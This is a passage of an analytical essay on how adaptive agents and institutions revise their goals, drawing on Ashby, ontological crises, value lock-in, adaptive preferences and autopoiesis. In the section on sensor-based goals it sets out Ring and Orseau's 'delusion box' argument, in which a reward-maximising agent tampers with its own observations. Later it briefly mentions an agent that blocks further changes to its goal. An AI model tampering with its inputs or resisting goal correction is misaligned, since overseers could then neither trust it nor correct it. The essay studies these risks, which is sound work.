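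De Blanc called the method ad hoc and too slow for large ontologies. Two models with 1,000 states each would need maps with a million entries. Other open problems include continuous models and agents whose sensors or motors change.

### Goals about sensor readings and goals about a learned model

The homeostat could never have had an ontological crisis, because it had no model of the world and its relays responded directly to the magnets. An agent that does have a model can avoid one too if its goal concerns only its sensor readings. For example, AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter, tries to maximise the numbers that arrive on a reward channel. *Unintended Consequences* (2026), which models how people revise their beliefs about causes, similarly makes utility a fixed variable and suggests that it is reasonable to assume the agent can always observe it.

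De Blanc found this unsatisfactory because designers care about the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy that the agent might manipulate. Hibbard presents Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau's argument showing when it would. They imagined a "delusion box" that lets an agent rewrite its own observations. Let *p* be the agent's probability that the box exists, and *r* the average reward it can earn honestly if the box does exist, on a scale from 0 to 1. Using the box is worth at least *p*, and ignoring it is worth at most *rp* + (1 − *p*), so the agent will use the box once *p* exceeds 1/(2 − *r*). For an agent that earns 0.8 honestly, this threshold is about 0.83, which the agent can reach by exploring.

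Hibbard proposed defining an agent's goal in two steps. The agent first learns a model of its environment, then searches that model for something that fits a description from its designers, such as "John Smith is healthy". The description could also include pictures, recordings or tables of numbers. Utility depends on what the model implies about John Smith, rather than on any one sensor reading.

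In a small example, the environment has three hidden variables, each true or false, and the agent can observe two of them. Its goal is to guess "the environment variable that is not observed". After a training period, this phrase matches exactly one variable in the model the agent has learned. The agent can overwrite its observations, but it doesn't, because that would make its guesses worse. This depends on the environment being slightly unpredictable because, as Hibbard noted, an agent with an accurate model of a fully predictable world would gain nothing from continuing to observe it.

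The description can match nothing in the learned model, or several things. If it matches nothing, the agent fails or keeps learning in case a match appears. A visible failure can prompt a designer to step in. Under de Blanc's method, which always produces an answer, the corridor agent would go to place four without any sign that the goal had been ambiguous.

### How people manage

The LessWrong wiki entry *Ontological Crisis* gives loss of faith in God as a clear human example of an ontological crisis. Wei Dai disagreed, arguing that a world of gods, oneself, other people and dumb matter isn't very different from the same world without the gods. A world of particles differs much more from both.

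According to *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, people mostly avoid the problem by keeping their old ontology and values and using physics only for particular calculations. An engineer can use quantum mechanics at work and go home to a family without deciding which patterns of particles count as pain. Dai thought this was rather clever but doubted that it would last in a future where people might have many copies of themselves or merge into group minds. For example, someone who values giving every person an equal say would have to decide how to count the copies.

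Dai also raised the possibility that no principled translation of human values exists. A commenter replied that the problem has too many solutions rather than none. The corridor example supports this reply, at least for simple goals. A program easily found maps, but the goal did not determine which one to use. However, a corridor is much simpler than human morality, and Dai was concerned with finding a map that people wouldn't regard as arbitrary.

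### Carrying concepts between learned models

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives conditions under which a concept is certain to survive a change of model. It considers two agents that make the same predictions about two parts of the world but explain them with different hidden quantities. The paper proves that if the first agent's quantity meets two conditions, mediation and redundancy, it must be a function of the second agent's quantity. Mediation means that once the quantity is known, neither part gives any further information about the other. Redundancy means that each part alone is enough to work out the quantity.

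Temperature is an example. Two well-separated chunks of a gas in equilibrium give almost the same temperature reading, and once someone knows the temperature, the details of one chunk reveal almost nothing about the other. The second agent's quantity also has to account for everything the two chunks have in common, including temperature, so it must determine the temperature. This gives a map from new states to old ones, like φ, but without an arbitrary choice. The problem facing de Blanc's temperature-keeping agent may therefore have been easier than it seemed.

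If the conditions hold approximately, so does the guarantee, and Wentworth and Lorell prove that no weaker conditions would provide it. But such quantities don't always exist. The two models must also agree in their predictions, and agents often change models because the old one made a wrong prediction. The corridor example doesn't meet this requirement, because the old model predicts that crossing takes three steps and the new one predicts four. In an online introduction to the paper, also called *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell report that a separate proof, meant to show that their simpler presentation lost no generality, had a fatal flaw, and that the problem remains open.

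Experiments with language models show how well an approximate map can work. A language model's internal state is a long list of numbers, and researchers can often find a direction in it that corresponds to a concept, such as truthfulness. They can use the direction to detect the concept, or add it to the state to push the model towards the concept. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) carried such directions between LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, using linear maps fitted on 12,800 neutral texts.

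One experiment used a reading direction from one model in a second model, in effect by translating the second model's state into the first model's terms and reading it there. This is *U*∘φ again, with a linear φ. Pushes have to be translated the other way, from the first model's terms into the second's. For truthfulness and sentiment, the transferred readings achieved 81 to 91 per cent of the above-chance accuracy of the second model's own readings, and the transferred pushes had 44 to 93 per cent of the effect of its own pushes. Readings transferred better than pushes in 11 of 12 cases, but nine cases were inconclusive by the thresholds set beforehand. The maps also fitted texts about the concepts less well than neutral texts.

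*Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) also carried concept directions from a smaller model to a larger one, and *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) carried them between models too. *Atlas-Alignment* (2025) found that a translated direction appears to work at best as well as one computed within the receiving model itself. None of this research tested a goal that a model was pursuing. A reading that is 85 per cent as good may be fine for sorting texts, but an agent that tries to maximise that reading could seek out the cases where it is wrong.

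Planning systems for robots come closer to carrying a goal. Some planners convert a photograph of the desired result into the same internal representation as their predictions, then choose actions whose predicted results are close to it. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) explains that this lets an operator change the goal without training a new reward predictor. It should also help when the representation changes, because the operator can convert the same photograph again. The photograph then serves the same purpose as Hibbard's description. *World Models* (2026), a survey, lists drift in the representation during training as an open problem. A match between the predicted result and the goal may also not be enough, since *Sampling-based Kinodynamic Planning with World Models* (2026) warns that reaching the goal in the learned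 model doesn't guarantee success in the real system.

In *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models*, Tamassia, De Smet and Marra (2026) attach the reward to a few symbolic parts of the model and let the rest learn freely. The system can then take on new goals without further practice if they use the same symbols. This keeps goals stable by fixing part of the ontology in advance, so it doesn't help if one of the symbols turns out to be a mistake.

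The closest modern relative of de Blanc's matching is probably *BIFROST* (2026), which moves robot controllers from simulation to reality. It trains one representation for both, partly by making matching situations lead to similar predicted next states. However, it learns from matched pairs of histories and the real task's rewards, so it never has to interpret an old goal without such help. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) identifies a related gap in methods that learn about an environment before receiving a goal. Researchers have tested these methods only in environments with fixed rules, not where goals and rules both keep changing.

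### Whether translation keeps the goal or changes it

One can argue that translation leaves the goal unchanged, because *U* stays the same. A commenter on *Ontological Crisis in Humans* made this case. The world produces the agent's picture of it, and the picture produces a value judgement, so together the two steps form a function from the world to values. On this view, the goal was always about the real world, and the agent has only learned how to state it. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) similarly defines a sound translation as one that attaches different symbols to the same objects, as "red" and the Latin "rubrum" do. The translation of "right end" passes this test, since both versions refer to the same wall.

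However, the map comes from outside the goal, and agents with the same *U* but different maps may behave differently. *U* can't be used to choose between the maps, because it can't score a new state until some map has translated it. The realistic agent of Everitt and colleagues can't avoid this problem, because it already needs a translation to work out which translation would best serve its present goal.

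Concepts can also split in ways that no map can repair. *The Specification Trap* (2025) discusses a system that learns to value transparency, in the sense of explaining its reasoning clearly. Once a system can produce clear explanations that don't match its actual reasoning, clarity and honesty separate, as "third from the left" and "next to the right end" did, and the old goal doesn't determine which to keep.

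Both arguments are right about some choices. If every map that fits about as well as the best one ranks new state *a* above new state *b*, the old goal has in effect determined that choice, and the translation preserves it. If those maps rank the two states differently, the agent has to add something the old goal did not contain. A designer could run the search many times, keep all the good maps, and have the agent ask a person whenever the maps imply different next actions. This would miss any map the search never found, but it would catch at least some ambiguities that a single best map hides.

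In Ashby's scheme, a new state *y* is acceptable after a translation when each essential variable *e*, with its limits *l* and *u*, satisfies

*l* ≤ *e*(φ(*y*)) ≤ *u*.

This translation resembles a third loop because the agent itself has changed which function it keeps within bounds. Where good maps disagree, the agent also chooses between two candidate variables, which is a small part of what a third loop does. But a third loop revises *E* or *B* because the variables have lost their meaning or nothing can hold them in bounds. A translation starts whenever the agent adopts a new model, even if every variable is well within its limits. The agent selects φ by how well the two models match under it, regardless of the results of pursuing the goal. The bounds stay the same, and the agent can't drop a variable or adopt an unrelated one.

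A translation therefore can't repair a goal that was wrong to begin with. Any better model of the British economy would still have contained the bank deposits that £M3 counted, so the translation would have worked and left the government with the same unhelpful target.

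## What judges the new variables: a fixed standard or none

Lawson could drop £M3 in 1987 because he could judge it against a further aim, low inflation. A third loop that revises a system's essential variables also needs a standard for judging them. But a designer seems to have to either make this standard permanent or let it change as freely as the variables it is used to judge.

### The dilemma in three steps

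Suppose a third loop's only instruction is to get its essential variables within bounds. Every state passes if the set *E* is empty, because no variable can fail, or if every lower limit is −∞ and every upper limit is +∞. An engineer could do this to a homeostat by disconnecting its relays. The machine would then count as perfectly adapted by this test, even though its magnets would swing to their stops and stay there.

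Forbidding those two moves doesn't help much. If *E* must contain at least one variable with finite bounds, the loop could still adopt the number of magnets on the machine, which is always four, and set bounds of 3 and 5. Similarly, an ambulance service could stop measuring arrival times and instead count the ambulances it owns. A designer can forbid this as well, but each ban applies a standard for what makes a variable worth keeping.

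Now suppose the designer writes the standard down as a function *Q*, which gives a score to each combination of *E* and *B*. The loop may accept a revision only if it raises the score, and *Q* itself never changes. *E* and *B* have then become settings that the loop adjusts for the sake of *Q*, just as the second loop adjusts *s*. The traffic supervisor in the German simulation worked this way, since it revised norms and never objectives. If *Q* counts inflation and should also have counted unemployment, no revision of *E* or *B* will put that right. The designer has moved lock-in up one level. (*The ECCO System* similarly describes the homeostat as having a fixed "meta-structure" and a variable internal structure.)

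Finally, if the loop may also revise *Q*, it can replace *Q* with a function that gives every combination the top score, which brings back the trivial solution. The designer could add a further standard, *Q*₂, for judging revisions of *Q*, but would then face the same choice about *Q*₂ and any *Q*₃ above it. The result is lock-in if the series ends in a standard that nobody can revise, and value drift if it doesn't, because nothing then seems to rule out any sequence of targets.

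### What Ashby's 1962 argument proves

In *Principles of the self-organizing system* (1962), Ashby argued that no machine can change its own organisation. The notebook *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* paraphrases his argument and explains that "organisation" here means the rule that determines the machine's next state from its current one.

Let *x* be the complete state of a machine and *f* its rule, so that the next state is *f*(*x*). Suppose the machine switches from *f* to another rule, *g*, whenever *x* enters some region *R*. One can then define a single rule *h*, which equals *g* inside *R* and *f* outside it. The machine has followed *h* from the start, so its rule never changed. If the machine keeps following *g* after *x* has left *R*, some part of it must record that the switch has happened, as the homeostat's stepping switches do. That part belongs to *x*, so a single rule can cover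 this case too.

Alternatively, something outside the machine may change the rule, but then the machine has not organised itself. The machine and that outside thing together form a larger machine, which again has one unchanging rule.

Ashby accepted "self-organising" in the sense of separate parts joining up, but he objected to the idea of a machine that changes by itself from a bad way of behaving to a good one. "No machine can be self-organizing in this sense," he wrote, in a passage quoted in *More on self-organisation varieties* (Berrisford, 2017). A machine can appear to do this only when it is coupled to another machine. In his introduction to a 2004 reprint of Ashby's paper, Jeffrey Goldstein accordingly attributed the homeostat's changes to random resetting at its upper level rather than an innate tendency to change.

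Even with a third loop, the complete system, including whatever does the revising, follows one rule that never changes. A designer therefore can't truthfully promise a system in which everything is open to revision.

But an unchanging rule needn't contain a standard. A program could pick a new essential variable every Monday from a stored table of random numbers. Its rule would never change, but its targets would still drift. People's values also change, even though the laws of physics don't. So Ashby's argument neither rules out drift nor proves that lock-in is unavoidable.

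The argument also doesn't establish where the other machine has to be. In Berrisford's example, two tennis players stop a match, agree on a new rule and start again, so the same people play the game and revise it, though never at the same time. According to Principia Cybernetica Web's *Self-Organizing System*, the cybernetician Heinz von Foerster placed the source of change further out, arguing that only organisms and their environments taken together organise themselves. For a firm, the other machine could be its board, its customers or its market.

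Berrisford infers that whatever plays this part must have a sense of better and worse to change a system from bad to good. Ashby thought that any such sense was relative, because an organisation that is good by one criterion may be bad by another. This argument makes it clearer why a criterion is needed, but doesn't supply one.

It also assumes that *x* includes, from the start, every variable the machine will ever have. This is easy to arrange for four magnets. Bich and Arnellos (2012), in *Autopoiesis, Autonomy, and Organizational Biology*, object that Ashby's framework covers fixed components that change state, whereas living things transform the components themselves. The argument would still hold if an observer listed every possible component in advance, but nobody could do this for a firm that has not yet invented the vocabulary it will use next.

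### A gap in the dilemma

The last step of the dilemma, from "no standard lasts forever" to "some revisions have no standard", is invalid. Each revision could have a standard that stays fixed while the revision takes place, even if no single standard governs them all, just as everyone has a mother though nobody is everyone's mother.

The middle step also treats all fixed standards alike, but a rule that money must grow by a certain percentage fixes much more than a rule that the residents decide by vote. So the dilemma does not logically cover every case, though whether the cases it misses are useful in practice depends on the standard.

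### Survival

Survival is a good candidate for the standard because it needs no designer. Ashby used it to define essential variables, and he thought that selection for persistence happened everywhere. Principia Cybernetica Web quotes him as saying that every machine, "as it goes to equilibrium, performs the corresponding act of selection". States that resist disturbance outlast those that don't. *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* calls his claim about every machine an overstatement, since some chaotic systems move through nearly all their possible states and never settle. Bad variables are also unlikely to pass the test of survival for long. A firm with comforting but useless measures will eventually run out of money, whatever its managers think of them.

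A single firm or machine cannot wait until it fails to learn which variables keep it going, because by then it is too late to revise its measures. Unlike a species, it has to predict those variables, and the prediction can go wrong in the same ways as any other measure.

Survival also isn't the purpose of most machines and public services. If its funding continued, an ambulance service could save money by never sending out an ambulance and still last for decades. Geoghegan and Pangaro describe Ashby's system as learning both to stay viable and to "get what it wants". These aims can conflict, and the second can't serve as the standard for a third loop, because that loop revises the system's goals.

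People can also disagree about what counts as survival. Nokia survived its move into mobile phones if judged by its name and legal identity, but not if judged by its products. A third loop that could choose its own definition of survival would always pass the test. Whether a living body's own organisation settles the definition is a separate question, but for machines and firms somebody has to choose one.

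### The judgement of the people served

A system that exists to serve people can ask them whether its new variables are better. People notice things the system doesn't record, and they can change their minds as they learn more. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 172 articles on fitting AI systems to human values and defined the task as an ongoing process between people and machines. It also noted that the machines' actions may shape how human values develop. If they do, people's verdict depends partly on the system they are judging.

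A system can affect the verdict without trying to persuade anybody, by changing what people can get. Elster (1983) explored this in *Sour Grapes* through the fable of a fox that can't reach some grapes and declares them sour. He called preferences that have adjusted to what is available "adaptive preferences". In the title chapter, he asked why the satisfaction of people's wants should be the criterion of justice if people tend to adjust their wants to their possibilities. Judged by the fox's present preferences, keeping the grapes from it does it no harm, but it has those preferences only because it expected to go without.

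In Ashby's terms, the fox has widened its bounds. In his preface to the 2016 edition of Elster's book, the philosopher Richard Holton makes a point that closely parallels the trivial solution. If people's preferences could adapt without limit, any action would satisfy them, so an instruction to satisfy them would give no guidance. Holton's summary includes a second objection, that the fox would have been better off with the grapes, however well it made do without them.

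This could mislead a third loop. Suppose an ambulance service may relax its limit on arrival times whenever at least 80 per cent of residents call the service acceptable. Ambulances take 8 minutes in the first year, 11 in the third and 15 in the sixth. Residents judge by what they are used to, so 85 per cent approve each time, and the limit rises with the delays. Residents have endorsed every increase, though hardly any of them would have accepted 15 minutes in the first year.

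Adapting one's preferences isn't always a mistake. Zinke argues in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* that it sometimes seems morally right to satisfy a preference by changing the preference instead of the facts. A runner with a permanent knee injury who takes up swimming is not deceiving herself. Elster called this character planning, in which a person knows what is out of reach and deliberately cultivates wants she can satisfy.

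*Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (Colburn, 2011) collects the differences Elster noted between adaptive preferences and character planning. Adaptive preferences tend to involve giving up more than circumstances require, as when an ambulance service that can manage 11 minutes moves its limit from 8 to 20. They also usually involve placing less value on what is out of reach. Character planning can match wants to possibilities exactly, and usually involves placing more value on what is available.

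Colburn treats these differences as typical signs of adaptive preferences rather than a definition. A lack of conscious thought can't be what makes such preferences bad, because people get hungry and sleepy without deciding to, and nobody objects. A person's approval of her own preferences isn't a reliable test either. Colburn borrows the philosopher Marilyn Friedman's example of a woman brought up to obey her husband. She wants to leave the dishes unwashed, but she also wants to be rid of such disobedient desires. Her considered disapproval of the desire seems less her own than the desire itself. Colburn proposes that adaptive preferences involve covert influence, meaning that they have an explanation the person is necessarily unaware of.

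This suggests a way to check a third loop. The ambulance service could tell residents that arrival times have nearly doubled, that a neighbouring town still manages 8 minutes, and how much it would cost to match that, then ask them again whether they approve of the new limit. If approval drops sharply, the earlier approval was probably sour grapes. If it doesn't, their approval is decent evidence for the new limit, although Friedman's example shows that people can sincerely endorse a standard that others have pressed on them.

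### A fixed procedure with open content

A designer can also fix how to choose the essential variables and leave open which ones to choose. Constitutions do something like this with their rules for elections and amendments. The procedure isn't a quantity with bounds, so it doesn't commit the system to any particular target. People who disagree about other things can accept the same procedure, and they can usually tell whether somebody has broken it.

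The main trouble is that a procedure may exclude very little. Suppose three groups of equal size vote on the variable that a city's traffic system should keep within bounds. Their preferences are:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commuters | Journey time | Accidents | Noise |
| Parents | Accidents | Noise | Journey time |
| Residents of main roads | Noise | Journey time | Accidents |

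The city starts with journey time. Somebody proposes noise instead, and the parents and main-road residents vote it through. The next proposal is accidents, which the commuters and parents prefer to noise. But the commuters and main-road residents prefer journey time to accidents, so a third vote restores journey time. Every replacement won two thirds of the vote. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described such cycles in the eighteenth century.

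A rule against bringing back a rejected variable would stop the cycle, but the result would then depend on the order of the proposals. Between noise and accidents, the city would end up with whichever variable was proposed second.

A procedure can also be used to remove itself. In March 1933 the German parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament. The act received the two-thirds majority that the constitution required for amendments, although the government had arrested or intimidated many of its opponents in parliament. Under West Germany's constitution of 1949, no amendment can change certain principles, including human dignity. The drafters deliberately locked in a small part of the content to limit drift in the rest. If they chose those principles well, the lock-in does very little harm.

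### Rebuilding the ship at sea

The philosopher Otto Neurath compared people revising their knowledge to sailors rebuilding their ship on the open sea. They can replace any plank, but only while standing on the others. A system could likewise revise its essential variables one at a time, judging each revision by the variables it leaves unchanged. Every revision would then have a standard, even though no variable would be permanently fixed. The last step of the dilemma leaves room for this option.

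The approach is most convincing when the values depend on one another. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report in *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) that many philosophers suspect values form networks of mutual support. Integrity, for example, may require both honesty and courage. A firm committed to integrity would then have a reason not to stop caring about honesty. The approach also resembles how people argue about ethics, since someone who wants to change a friend's mind about one thing usually appeals to something else the friend already believes.

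However, a network can drift as a whole. For example, suppose points on a line represent five values, all starting at 0. A new value is acceptable if it is at most 1 above the average of the other four. The system replaces each original value in turn, each time going as far as the test allows.

| Revision | Average of the other four values | New value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
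| 3 | 0.56 | 1.56 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 1.95 |
| 5 | 1.44 | 2.44 |

After five revisions, none of the original values remains, and four of the five new ones would have failed the test against the original set. If the system keeps replacing the oldest value, each new one is about 0.4 higher than the last, and after 50 revisions they are all near 20. The test keeps the values close to one another but doesn't limit how far the whole set can drift.

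The worst case is that every revision goes in the same direction, because revisions in random directions would partly cancel out. This is still realistic if the same pressure influences every revision, as a need for advertising revenue might.

Revising essential variables one at a time, as in Neurath's ship, can also leave a system stuck. Suppose a factory pays its managers by output and schedules its machines for output. Switching only the pay or only the schedules to quality would put the two in conflict. Switching both together might work well, but a rule that allows only one revision at a time would prevent it.

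### The cases against lock-in and against drift

How bad lock-in would be depends partly on how long it could last. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, would make it possible for an institution to last for millions of years or more. They reasoned that computers can store a detailed statement of the institution's values without letting errors build up, that AI systems could keep carrying out those values, and that a sufficiently powerful institution could stop anyone from disrupting it.

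Finnveden and colleagues also examined what has made institutions unstable in the past, including foreign intervention, ageing and death, and technological or social changes that favoured new values. The case against lock-in follows from these causes. Some terrible regimes ended because the ruler died or another country invaded. A society that removed such causes of change would also lose some of its ways of correcting mistakes, including mistakes that nobody had yet recognised.

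The claim that lock-in could last so long is contested. Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”* lists it among the weakest points of the blog's own series, which had relied on it. The post calls the original discussion "pretty hand-wavy" and acknowledges criticism from another blog, Overcoming Bias, and the lack of an in-depth technical report. *AGI and Lock-in* later provided that report. It mainly concerns what AGI would make feasible, and it separately considers whether such stability would be good and how likely it is. No experiment can check a forecast about the next million years, so the argument depends heavily on how complete its list of causes of instability is.

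The word "lock-in" also has more than one definition. One definition in *What is lock in* counts any property of the world that will very probably hold for a very long time. By this definition, a lasting abolition of slavery would be lock-in, even if every generation reconsidered the question and reached the same answer. Riedel's own definition requires a single AGI at the top of the world order, with values that never change. The important question for a third loop is whether anybody could still correct a target that turned out to be wrong. A target that lasts a long time may still be correctable, because it may have lasted simply by passing fair tests.

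Edelman and colleagues use social media as an example to argue against drift. A user wants meaningful connection. The recommendation system measures engagement, the company counts daily active users, and investors look at quarterly revenue. Each measure has some relationship to the one before it, and nobody decides that connection has stopped mattering. Yet the user may end up scrolling compulsively, and somebody who looked only at the user's choices would conclude that the user wanted to scroll.

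Edelman and colleagues do not want values to be fixed. They object to models that record what people prefer but not why, because such models can't distinguish moral progress from arbitrary change. In a list of preferences, the shift from accepting slavery to rejecting it looks like any other shift. They want to separate changes that people would endorse after reflection from changes that come from manipulation or outside pressure. This view is consistent with opposing lock-in.

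Drift can lead to lock-in. Suppose a system's targets change at random, and one possible target in a hundred would make the system block all further changes, as an agent that protects its goal would. The chance of avoiding such targets over 100 changes is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. Over 500 changes it is less than 1 per cent. Once the system reached such a target, it would keep it whether or not the target was any good.

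### Aligning AI and institutions together

Edelman and colleagues propose full-stack alignment, which means shaping AI systems and institutions at the same time so that both fit what people value. A correction to the AI alone would probably not last, because a recommendation system that supported real connection between people would still belong to a company under pressure to raise its revenue. The company sets the AI's standard, and its own standard comes from the market.

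They give two other reasons why institutions fail to serve people's values. First, shared goals can be hard to express. In education, for example, political pressure focuses debate on test scores, and a common wish for creative or well-rounded citizens never becomes an explicit aim. Second, renegotiation is slow. Regulation and democratic feedback take years or decades, while technology changes much faster.

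As a remedy, Edelman and colleagues propose building "thick models of value", which represent the reasons for a value and its connections to other values. An assistant with such a model might learn that a user who asks about health wants vitality and joy more than the longest possible life. The models would also separate values, such as love and responsibility, from fads and addictions. They compare the models to a grammar, which limits what can count as a sentence but leaves people free to choose what they say.

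The proposal combines several of the possible standards. The grammar is a fixed procedure with open content, the test of reflection relies on the judgement of the people served, and the links between values allow each to be revised while the others stay in place, like the planks of Neurath's ship. This combination may be stronger than any of its parts. For example, if a system kept its reasons for each of 50 revisions, a reviewer could compare the latest value with the original purpose and see how far apart they are.

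But somebody still has to write the grammar. Edelman and colleagues criticise "laundering" preferences (correcting them for bias) because the method can't determine what counts as full information. Their own test has a similar problem, since somebody must decide how much reflection is enough and when advice or advertising becomes outside pressure. They reply that philosophical models of moral learning can ground these distinctions. But philosophers disagree about such models, so an institution would have to choose one and would need a standard for choosing.

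There is little practical experience to go on. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as still mostly theoretical, with few existing implementations.

Aligning everything together could also remove an independent check. If a company's AI and its regulator both use a model of value that leaves out noise, neither will notice the omission. A regulator with a different model would catch some of these errors, but it would also disagree with the company more often, which would slow the renegotiation that Edelman and colleagues want to speed up.

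## Whether a living system supplies its own standard

Somebody has to choose the standard for a firm or a machine, and may choose badly. Some biologists and philosophers argue that living things don't have this problem, because an organism must continually do certain things to stay in existence. On this view, that need alone determines which variables are essential to the organism and what their limits are, so no designer chose the limits and the organism can't loosen them just to stay within them.

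### Self-production

The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela developed this idea in the early 1970s under the name autopoiesis, from the Greek for self-production. A bacterium takes in sugar and uses it to build enzymes and a membrane. The enzymes drive the reactions that build more of both, and the membrane keeps everything close enough together to react. By contrast, a car factory makes cars but depends on other firms for its walls and robots.

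Maturana and Varela called this pattern of production the cell's organisation, and the material that carries it out at any moment its structure. The structure can vary a good deal as long as the organisation continues. The philosopher Hans Jonas had already linked this kind of existence to goals. A stone persists without doing anything, but an organism has to act to persist, so "to be" is its intrinsic goal. Barandiaran and Egbert quote Jonas's phrase in *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency* (2013).

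In *Life After Ashby* (2010), Tom Froese and John Stewart argued that early autopoietic theory had taken over much of Ashby's framework. Maturana and Varela had cited Ashby, referred to ultrastability, and borrowed his remark that a machine's materials are irrelevant. Read this way, an autopoietic system is stable by default and changes only when something outside disturbs it, which makes it a poor model of life. Bich and Arnellos, whose objection to Ashby's fixed components came up earlier, wrote their paper as a reply to this argument. They hold that the two frameworks are incompatible, for several reasons:

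- Ashby's "organisation" is a rule for changes of state, while Maturana and Varela's is a set of connections between processes that produce components.
- Maturana and Varela dismissed only those properties of the materials that play no part in self-production.
- Maturana's reference to ultrastability concerned the nervous system, which the organism has to produce before it can operate.

Bich and Arnellos accept that Maturana's theory is too abstract and says too little about adaptation and energy. They make a good case that Ashby's and Maturana's theories use the same words for different things. However, one passage they quote from Maturana calls the circular organisation "a homeostatic system" whose function is to maintain itself. So something stays constant in both theories. For Ashby it is a list of quantities such as blood glucose, and for Maturana it is self-production, which determines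 how much glucose the animal needs.

Autopoiesis has had little influence on mainstream biology. *From autopoiesis to self-optimization* (Froese, Weber and colleagues, 2023) attributes this mainly to the difficulty of deriving specific working hypotheses from the theory. Barandiaran and Egbert's model is more specific.

### A metabolism that sets its own limits

Barandiaran and Egbert saw two faults in earlier models. Crossing a limit usually meant death, so the models left out failures that the organism could reverse. Modellers also tended to set the limits by hand, separately from the processes that kept the organism alive or guided its behaviour.

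Their simulated cell has a metabolism with only two quantities. *A* is the concentration of all the chemicals that make up the metabolism, and *F* is the concentration of food. Two units of *A* can turn one unit of food into a third unit of *A*, and this reaction can also run backwards. Meanwhile, *A* decays into waste. With the reaction rates that Barandiaran and Egbert chose, *A* changes according to

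d*A*/d*t* = 0.5*FA*² − 0.075*A*³ − *A*.

The first term is growth, the second is the backward reaction and the third is decay. When *F* is fixed at 1.4, *A* stops changing at three levels: 0, 1.76 and 7.57. A cell that starts below 1.76 decays to 0 and dies. One that starts above 1.76 moves towards 7.57 and stays there. So 1.76 is a lower limit on *A*, although nobody wrote it into the model as a limit. Solving the equation for other amounts of food shows how the limit moves:

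| Food *F* | Lower limit on *A* | Level at which *A* settles if above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | No level is enough | – |
| 1.1 | 3.33 | 4.00 |
| 1.4 | 1.76 | 7.57 |
| 2.0 | 1.09 | 12.24 |

In Ashby's scheme, the limits *l* and *u* are fixed numbers, but here the lower limit depends on the food supply and the reaction rates. A cell can lower that limit only by finding more food or changing its chemistry, so it can't use the trivial solution of widening every bound.

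The model also allows for reversible failure. A cell with *A* at 5 where food is 1.0 is losing *A* and will die if nothing changes, but *A* is still well above 0, and raising the food to 1.4 would make the cell grow again. Barandiaran and Egbert call such a state precarious, and they call a state viable if the cell would survive with its food unchanged. In a third region, which they call terminal, the cell is still alive but no change in food can save it, because food can increase only so fast. The membrane might limit how much enters at a time, for example. Ashby needed two sets of limits, one to trigger a change and one at which the animal dies. Here the chemistry supplies the first, and the speed at which food can arrive determines the point after which the cell cannot recover.

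Each precarious state has a slowest steady increase in food that would return the cell to a viable state in time. Barandiaran and Egbert call the full set of these minimum rates the normative field. A slow increase is enough for a cell with plenty of *A*, because it has time, but a cell short of both *A* and food needs a fast one. Behaviour follows the norm when its effect on the food supply correlates positively with this field, and goes against it when the correlation is negative.

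### Following the norm, and dying anyway

Barandiaran and Egbert gave the cell some behaviour by letting it swim in a space where food is most concentrated in the middle. It swims roughly like the bacterium *E. coli*, going straight while the food concentration seems to be rising and otherwise turning in a random direction. Its sensing is noisy, so it makes mistakes.

They show three typical runs from different starting distances. One cell drifted slightly away from the food at first. By the time it was heading towards the food, *A* was down to about 2, and the cell died. Another started in the precarious region, moved towards the food, wandered off, and then reached the viable region. It left once before returning to stay. The third also survived. These runs illustrate the definitions, but three are too few to show how often such cells live or die.

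In a simplified version, the cell always swims straight towards the food. It then survives from more starting states, but not from all of them. Suppose two cells start at the same spot, where food is 1.0. By the model's equations, if a cell's *A* starts at 5, it drops to about 4.4 before the food is rich enough, and then recovers. A cell whose *A* starts at 2 dies, even though it swims towards the food the whole time. Barandiaran and Egbert call starting states like the second cell's futile.

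The cell senses food but not its own *A*. This works because more food is always better in this model. If too much food were harmful, the cell would still swim into harmful concentrations. Barandiaran and Egbert suggest making the swimming depend on *A* as well, and cite experiments showing that many species of bacteria adjust their movement to their metabolism.

A larger limitation for a third loop is that nothing in the cell contains the norm. The norm is a fact about what would happen to the cell under different conditions, and Barandiaran and Egbert say that it has no causal effect. A third loop needs something that accepts or rejects revisions, which this cell lacks. The cell also couldn't revise its limits, because its reaction rates never change.

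Real organisms can shift their limits. Barandiaran and Egbert mention that animals exposed gradually to a poison can survive doses that would once have killed them. This is relaxation in the sense used here, but the animal's body has to change, whereas a board of directors can relax a limit by editing a document, whether or not the firm can survive at the new level.

### Organisms without a fixed list

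If organisms can shift their limits, perhaps they can also replace their essential variables. Kathryn Nave, a philosopher at Edinburgh, argues for something close to this in criticising the free energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston proposed as a general account of how things persist. The principle describes an organism by a fixed probability distribution over the states in which it is usually found. On this account, surviving means avoiding surprising states, those with a low probability under that distribution.

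In *Every body's gotta eat*, Nave (2022) objects that this treats an organism as a machine, with parts and rules that never change. "Organisms are constrained by neither," she writes. When glucose runs short and lactose is plentiful, *E. coli* starts to digest lactose. One of the genes it needs for this may have come from another organism. Before it had that gene, an accurate list of its possible states would not have included living on lactose. Under the free energy principle, gaining this ability should count as the end of one system and the start of another, but most people would say the same bacterium had learned to eat something new.

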